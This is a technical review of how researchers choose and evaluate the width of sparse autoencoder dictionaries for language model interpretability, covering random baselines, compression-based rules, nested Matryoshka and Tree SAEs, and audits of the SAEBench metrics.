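In factor analysis, unrelated variables have eigenvalues above 1 only because the sample is finite, so a random baseline corrects for sampling error. But a wider SAE dictionary would reconstruct Gaussian vectors slightly better even with unlimited data, because more directions cover the space more closely. A random baseline for SAEs therefore mainly corrects for the dictionary's flexibility, and it is still needed however much data there is.

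### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues kept real text as the input and randomized the network instead. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a larger language model wrote a description from examples of text that activated the latent. It then tried to identify from the description which tokens in other examples activated the latent.

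The descriptions worked about as well for many of the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. Scores then fell to nearly chance. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can learn an easily described latent for that word.

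In the trained networks, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while most latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. The interpretability score doesn't measure this difference. Heap and colleagues got similar results on one model with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the activation dimension, so the score would not help a researcher choose among those widths either.

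A test with known answers can separate trained from random networks much better. Shi and colleagues describe a study that used SAE latents from networks trained on chess games to reconstruct the positions of the pieces. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained network and 0.01 on a random one. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so even the best SAEs missed some of the available information.

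### Dictionaries with random directions

A third kind of baseline keeps the text and the trained network but randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the encoder directions stayed fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

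The baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on the main metrics. They reached 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a review. On causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, the baselines scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for full training.

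However, these comparisons use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did well on all the measures. The table gives the results for one type of SAE with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
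| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally perpendicular to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers the reachable cosine from 0.6 to about 0.31. With that minimum, the SAE explained 69 percent of the variance and scored 0.64 on probing with one latent and 0.68 on causal editing, which is fairly close to full training.

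Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A wide dictionary could therefore score well on probing just because of its size, so the score is a poor guide to width unless the researcher also reports a random baseline of the same width.

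In a test by Makelov and colleagues, SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse than SAEs with trained decoders. Both kinds were trained on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The researchers tried to change what GPT-2 Small represented about the names by swapping a few latents, then checked whether the model's next word changed as it would if they had replaced the whole activation. With trained decoders, swapping two to six latents could change which name came first and, to a small extent, the name of the recipient. An SAE does well on this test only if it concentrates a property in a few latents, which random directions are unlikely to do.

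But the frozen decoders did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, which often needed 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect. Learned directions therefore did better in this test only in specialized dictionaries, whereas researchers normally train SAEs on general text. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and better-tuned ones might do better.

An SAE may fail to recover the true features even when its width and L0 are correct. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number of active latents, explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered just three features. The case is demanding because k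 ln(n/k) is about 101, roughly the number of dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three SAE types recovered 7 to 9 percent.

### Testing the next block of latents

These baselines test a whole dictionary, or a score that researchers use to judge one. An SAE can beat them easily even if half its latents are superfluous. Horn's rule checks each factor in turn, so its counterpart would have to check whether the next block of latents improves the dictionary by more than chance. It should also follow the later versions of parallel analysis, which simulate data that already contain the accepted factors. A researcher could take these steps:

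1. Train an SAE with n latents and measure the covariance of its reconstruction errors.
2. Create artificial activations by adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the SAE's reconstructions.
3. Train SAEs with n latents and with a block of additional latents, on both the real and the artificial activations.
4. Keep the block if it reduces the error more on the real activations, and repeat with the wider SAE.

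Nobody appears to have published a rule of this kind. It would solve the problem of the two Gaussian clusters, where extra latents always lower the training loss. Artificial data built from an SAE with one latent per cluster would look just like the original data, so extra latents would lower the loss equally on both, and the researcher would stop at two latents.

The chosen width would still depend on k, the number of latents that can be active at once. In the example of three colours and three shapes, the procedure would stop at six latents if k is two and at nine if k is one.

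A larger problem is that, with enough data, real structure always exceeds the level expected by chance. Tests for the number of factors accept minor factors in large samples. Similarly, with billions of tokens, the procedure would probably accept the separate latents for kinds of base64 text and the extra latents along a curve, and continue to a width that few researchers can afford to train.

Existing statistical tests examine individual latents in an already trained SAE. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that researchers who test thousands of latents against a task will find many false matches. At a significance level of 5 percent, about 500 of 10,000 irrelevant latents would pass. The paper's remedy is to use knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another but no connection of their own to the task. The researcher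 keeps a latent only if it is clearly more informative about the task than its copy.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects latents on one part of a text collection and tests them on another. Across 600 latents from two Pythia models, the selected latents passed at a rate of 0.46, compared with 0.07 for controls matched on how often they fire. The choice of control matters. Almost any latent would beat another set of controls, which scored at most 1.2 on a measure with a threshold of 4, while the latents they were based on scored 137 to 187.

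Counting the latents that pass would not give a width either, because the count depends on the task.

### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do propose a rule for choosing the width, along with L0. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active latents for each token. Among SAEs whose reconstruction error is within a chosen limit, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits. If L0 of the n latents are active and each activation takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

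L0 × (B + log₂ n)

The term log₂ n is the number of bits needed to identify one active latent. A wider dictionary takes more bits to identify each active latent, but usually needs fewer active latents for the same error.

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation vector directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens takes 2,006 bits by the formula, 1,999 to identify the latent and 7 for its value. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits because they multiply these two numbers instead of adding them. The intermediate SAE still takes the fewest bits, but the comparison favours it because it explains only 93 percent of the variance, while the other two methods are exact.

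To apply the rule, the researcher trains SAEs with different widths and values of L0 that all meet the error limit. The researcher then rounds the activations as coarsely as the limit allows and calculates the number of bits from how often each value occurs. Ayonrinde and colleagues did this for images of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned almost complete digits. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes. This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to break up handwriting.

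On a language model, the rule may favor widths too large to be practical. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives the k needed at each width to leave 37.4 percent of the variance unexplained, and the table also lists the resulting description length with B = 7.

| Width | k needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 181 | 4,000 |
| 65,536 | 102 | 2,300 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 1,500 |
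| 262,144 | 44 | 1,100 |
| 524,288 | 32 | 830 |

Each doubling adds one bit per active latent but reduces the number of active latents by 27 to 44 percent. At the last width, a 4 percent reduction would be enough to justify another doubling. These figures rely on a fitted curve and a simple code, but they suggest that the description is shortest at a width well beyond half a million latents.

The formula leaves out the decoder, which also takes more bits to describe as the dictionary widens. For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder takes 25,000 × 768 × 7 = 134 million bits. That is 134 bits per token if the sender transmits a million tokens, but only 0.13 for a billion. BIC's penalty per observation also shrinks as the sample grows. Sending more tokens doesn't reduce the bits per token needed to identify the active latents, because the sender has to identify them again for every token.

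### The choice of code

Description length can discourage some of the splitting that sparsity encourages. Suppose that two features each occur on 10 percent of inputs, independently and at a fixed strength. An SAE can have one latent for each, or a third latent for the two together, in which case the other two fire only when their feature occurs alone. The third latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If the sender encodes each latent separately, a latent that is active on a share p of inputs costs

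H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. Two latents cost 0.94 bits in total and three cost 0.95, so the rule keeps two. If the features occur together on 8 percent of inputs, three latents cost only 0.69 bits and the rule prefers the split.

However, the result depends on how the sender encodes the latents. In the example of colours and shapes, identifying two of six latents takes 2 × log₂ 6 ≈ 5.2 bits, while identifying one of nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2, which favours the nine combinations. But a code that uses the fact that exactly one colour and one shape are always active needs only log₂ 3 bits for each, or about 3.2 in total. The six latents then have the shorter description overall, because their decoder has six directions instead of nine.

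With the simpler code, the preferred dictionary depends on the amount of data. The three additional directions take 16,128 bits to encode in 768 dimensions at 7 bits per entry. Using combinations saves 2 bits per input, so the nine latents give a shorter total description once there are more than 8,064 inputs.

Absorption gives the same kind of result. In the earlier example, a parent feature occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child on 10 percent. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the correct latents take H(0.4) + H(0.1) = 1.44 bits, while the absorbed ones, which never fire together, take H(0.3) + H(0.1) = 1.35 bits. The rule therefore selects the absorbed latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code that encodes the child only when the parent is active, which reduces the correct latents to 1.30 bits. But a code that uses the fact that the absorbed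 latents never fire together also requires 1.30 bits.

In both examples, the two dictionaries label the same set of inputs differently, so the shortest possible code for the active latents has the same length for both. One dictionary can have a shorter total description only if its decoder takes fewer bits to describe or if the code is restricted. Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the code by requiring that a person can understand each latent without knowing which others are active. That is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it is based on the reader's needs rather than on the network.

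### Bayesian models that infer the number of features

Bayesian statisticians can treat the number of features as unknown and infer it together with the features. A common prior is the Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005. It treats inputs as customers choosing from an unlimited number of dishes, each of which stands for a feature. The i-th customer takes each existing dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, then tries a random number of new dishes, α/i on average.

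Each customer takes α dishes on average, so α is the expected L0. It also sets the expected number of features after N inputs, which is

α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ α × (ln N + 0.58)

With α = 40 and a billion tokens, the expected number of features under the prior is about 850. An extended version has a second parameter that controls how often tokens share features. This parameter is 1 in the original process. Raising it to 1,000 increases the expected number of features to about 550,000, while L0 stays at 40. The analyst's choice of these parameters is therefore still an assumption about the number of features.

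Data can outweigh the prior, but most easily for common features, which dictionaries of almost any width would include. The choice between a wide dictionary and a very wide one mostly concerns rare features, for which there is less evidence and the prior matters more. These models also usually assume that whatever the features leave unexplained is Gaussian noise. If the analyst fixes the noise variance at a low value, the model needs more features to fit the data, so the variance acts much like the error limit in the description-length rule. Estimating the variance from the data avoids this choice, but if no finite dictionary is exactly right, the inferred number of features can keep growing as data accumulate.

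## Nested dictionaries and choosing width by task

A researcher who can't find one best width can train nested dictionaries of several widths and keep them all, or choose a different width for each task.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) took the name of their method from Russian nesting dolls. The researcher picks a series of widths, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 form the next, and so on up to the full width. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, training minimizes

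‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the i-th dictionary alone. An ordinary SAE has only the last of these terms. The first 2,048 latents therefore have to reconstruct the input as well as they can by themselves, and also work as part of every larger dictionary.

This penalizes absorption. In the earlier example, a parent feature occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child on 10 percent. Suppose the parent's latent forms the inner dictionary and both latents form the outer one. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the parent's latent is off whenever the child is present, so the inner dictionary misses both features on that 10 percent of inputs.

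| Dictionary | Squared error, first latent only | Squared error, both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Parent absorbed by child | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Parent slightly mixed with child | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

Absorption doubles the total error, which outweighs the 0.06λ reduction in L1 penalty unless λ is large. The total error is smallest, lower even than the correct dictionary's, when the first latent points along f₁ + 0.16f₂, where f₁ is the parent's direction and f₂ the child's. Nesting thus replaces absorption with hedging, though the hedging is milder than in a separate dictionary with a single latent, which would point along f₁ + 0.30f₂.

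On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the nested SAE, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. The nested SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. However, the nested SAE explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 percent longer to train.

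They also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer fired on it. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

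The researcher still has to choose the number of levels, their widths, and how much weight to give each level's error. An ordinary SAE is the special case with one level. With three levels instead of five, the SAE preserved the network's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten levels, absorption was slightly lower than with five, but the predictions and interpretability scores were much worse. When Bussmann and colleagues weighted each level's error by the number of latents it added, the SAE preserved the predictions better but had more absorption.

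### Levels without a hierarchy

The loss rewards inner latents for reducing error, which a latent can do because its feature is common or strong, even if it isn't general. If one feature occurs on 10 percent of inputs and an unrelated one of equal strength on 1 percent, a small inner dictionary will include the first, and the second will appear only at an outer level. A latent's level is therefore poor evidence that the network represents its feature as the parent of others.

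Nesting might also do harm where no hierarchy exists. Shi and colleagues report that on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which has 3,200 equally common features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered only one feature. But a BatchTopK SAE without nesting did almost as badly, so nesting may not be the cause. On networks trained to play chess, Bussmann and colleagues found that a nested SAE did about as well as other types at low L0 and somewhat worse at an L0 above 150.

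Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. Each latent outside the first level either has an assigned parent or stands alone, and a latent with a parent can fire only when its parent does. Training uses the same kind of multi-level loss and periodically moves dead latents to parents whose inputs are still reconstructed poorly. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better, but many of their latents were dead.

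Cao and colleagues also show how easily a researcher can mistake coincidence for hierarchy. In a common test, one latent counts as another's parent if it fires on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. By this test, a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "today", was the parent of one that fired on political words such as "Republican", even though the time latent was only weakly active on those words. Another latent, which had no clear meaning, fired on about 20 percent of all tokens and so passed as the parent of most others.

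They therefore also train a classifier to detect when the child fires, and require both latents' decoder directions to be among the five that best match the classifier's direction. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other types. This helps someone who wants to browse a dictionary by topic, but it is weak evidence that the network organizes its features in a tree. A Tree SAE has parents and children whatever the data look like, and its loss pushes their directions to fit together.

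In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) argue that nested latents are still redundant and vary between training runs. They trained a Matryoshka SAE of about 65,000 latents seven times. After each run, they kept the smallest group of inner latents that accounted for 90 percent of the estimated influence on the network's predictions, and began the next run with those latents' encoder directions fixed. The groups selected after the last two runs had 197 latents in common. This number overstates how many latents would reappear independently, because the last run started with their encoder directions fixed.

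### Joint training and linking afterwards

Goldberg's procedure in factor analysis also keeps several levels, but the analyst extracts each level separately and then links the levels by correlating their factor scores. A broad factor can split and have no counterpart at the next level. In a Matryoshka SAE, the broad latent remains because every larger dictionary contains the smaller ones. Unrotated principal components are also nested, since the first three stay the same when the analyst extracts a fourth, but rotating each level separately breaks the nesting.

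Joint training also lets the outer levels influence the inner ones, whereas a component never depends on those extracted after it. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked this influence, absorption improved at low L0, but a single latent identified known concepts less well and the network's predictions got worse. The inner level of a Matryoshka SAE is therefore a compromise, and differs from a dictionary trained at that width alone.

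For the model trained on children's stories, they also used a procedure much closer to Goldberg's. They trained six ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents and compared latents at neighbouring widths. They linked a latent in the wider SAE (the child) to one in the narrower SAE (the parent) if their activations were similar enough on inputs where the child was active. Many latents had more than one parent, but the published diagrams show only the strongest link for each, so they look more like trees than the full set of links does.

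### What happens to benchmark scores as width grows

Someone with a particular task in mind can instead train SAEs of several widths and keep the one that does best, as Leask and colleagues advise. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *SAEBench*, training more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and scoring them on eight measures.

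One of these, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data containing only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researcher switches off the 20 latents most closely related to gender and measures how much the classifier improves on data where gender and profession are unrelated. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

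| Use | Most SAEs, as width grows | Matryoshka SAEs, as width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the network's predictions | Better | Better |
| Describing latents in words | Better | Better |
| Detecting a known concept with one latent | Little change | Little change |
| Detecting first letters without gaps (absorption) | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | Worse | Mostly better |

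These results are for SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 on Gemma 2 2B. Google's SAEs, with up to a million latents, showed a similar pattern, as wider ones had better predictions and descriptions but worse absorption and concept removal. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents used for concept removal from 5 to 500, most types of SAE still did worse at the greater width, which suggests that the decline isn't only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary.

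All the SAEs in the main comparison were trained on the same 500 million tokens. Gao and colleagues estimated that for GPT-4, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about six times as many tokens, so the widest SAEs may have been undertrained. Undertraining probably explains only part of the pattern, because most scores for the SAEs with 16,000 latents had nearly levelled off by 50 million tokens.

### Chess positions as known answers

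Measures based on known properties can distinguish widths that look the same by other measures. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. The networks never see the board, but they track it internally. For each of 768 possible facts about a chess position, such as a white knight on f3, the researchers found the latent that detected it best, then averaged the accuracy scores. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board from latents that were right at least 95 percent of the time.

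SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, L0 and how well they preserved the network's predictions, but the wider ones scored higher on both board measures.

This comparison shows the limits of the usual measures more clearly than it shows the right width. The researchers expected the wider SAEs to do better because they had more capacity, and they took the higher scores as a sign that their new measures worked. The first measure also picks the best latent for each fact, so a wider dictionary has more chances to match a fact by luck. The comparison covers only two widths, so it can't show where the improvement ends.

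The scores also depend on which facts are tested. Besides the positions of pieces, the researchers tested strategic properties they had chosen themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned. Shi and colleagues report that even classifiers trained directly on the activations fell short of an accuracy score of 0.95 for 6 of 15 strategic properties, so a latent may be missing because the network represents the property poorly. Easy facts, however, can inflate the scores. In the first layer, where the network has little information about the board, the reconstruction score was 0.52 when it included pieces still on their starting squares and 0.01 when it did not.

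### An audit of the measures

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the SAEBench measures. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, when they should rise, and compared some of them with how well SAEs recovered known features in artificial data.

The two concept-removal measures failed, and Chanin recommends using neither. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training progressed. Even with only ten switched off, spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation was very noisy in some settings. With 50 latents, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores had to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably separate them.

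This removes much of the evidence that wide dictionaries are worse at isolating concepts, and some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. The results on absorption remain, but Chanin, who helped develop that measure, did not audit it because it detects one fault rather than measuring overall quality. Shi and colleagues note that Matryoshka SAEs also lead on causal editing, a test that gave repeatable results in the audit. Whether its scores agree with the true features is unknown, because the test needs a real language model, whose true features are not known.

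Apart from the reconstruction measures, the most reliable measure was a version of the probing test that used 113 data sets instead of five. When the test used one latent, a difference of only 0.004 was enough to tell two SAEs apart. But even a precise test may be too easy to separate good dictionaries. On artificial data, with 16 latents per concept, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the average cosine between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

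Small design choices are even harder to judge. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four inner levels, using three seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the versions by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. These experiments compared types of SAE, values of L0 and numbers of levels, so they don't show whether even the better measures rank widths correctly.

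### Tuning on known concepts to find unknown ones

Most of these tests need a list of concepts and labelled examples of each. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) define the ideal dictionary as having one latent for each concept in a chosen set, so its width is the number of concepts in that set. If the set contains "dog" but no breeds, separate latents for labradors and poodles are duplicates, but someone studying breeds would need both.

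A researcher who uses an SAE to discover what a network represents doesn't have this list. If they choose the width by a test on professions, languages and first letters, they assume that the same width also suits the unknown features. This is doubtful because concepts with large labelled data sets tend to be common, and even narrow dictionaries can learn common features. A dictionary wide enough for them may leave out a rare feature that the researcher most wants to find.

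When the concept is known, however, an SAE is often unnecessary. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary classifiers trained on the activations, including when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. Task scores are therefore most useful for choosing a width when a simpler method may work better than an SAE.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing their discoveries. If a latent seems to represent an unexpected property, they can collect new examples, change the latent's activation and check whether the network's output changes as predicted. A successful test supports that interpretation of the latent at any dictionary width, but it doesn't reveal which features the dictionary missed.
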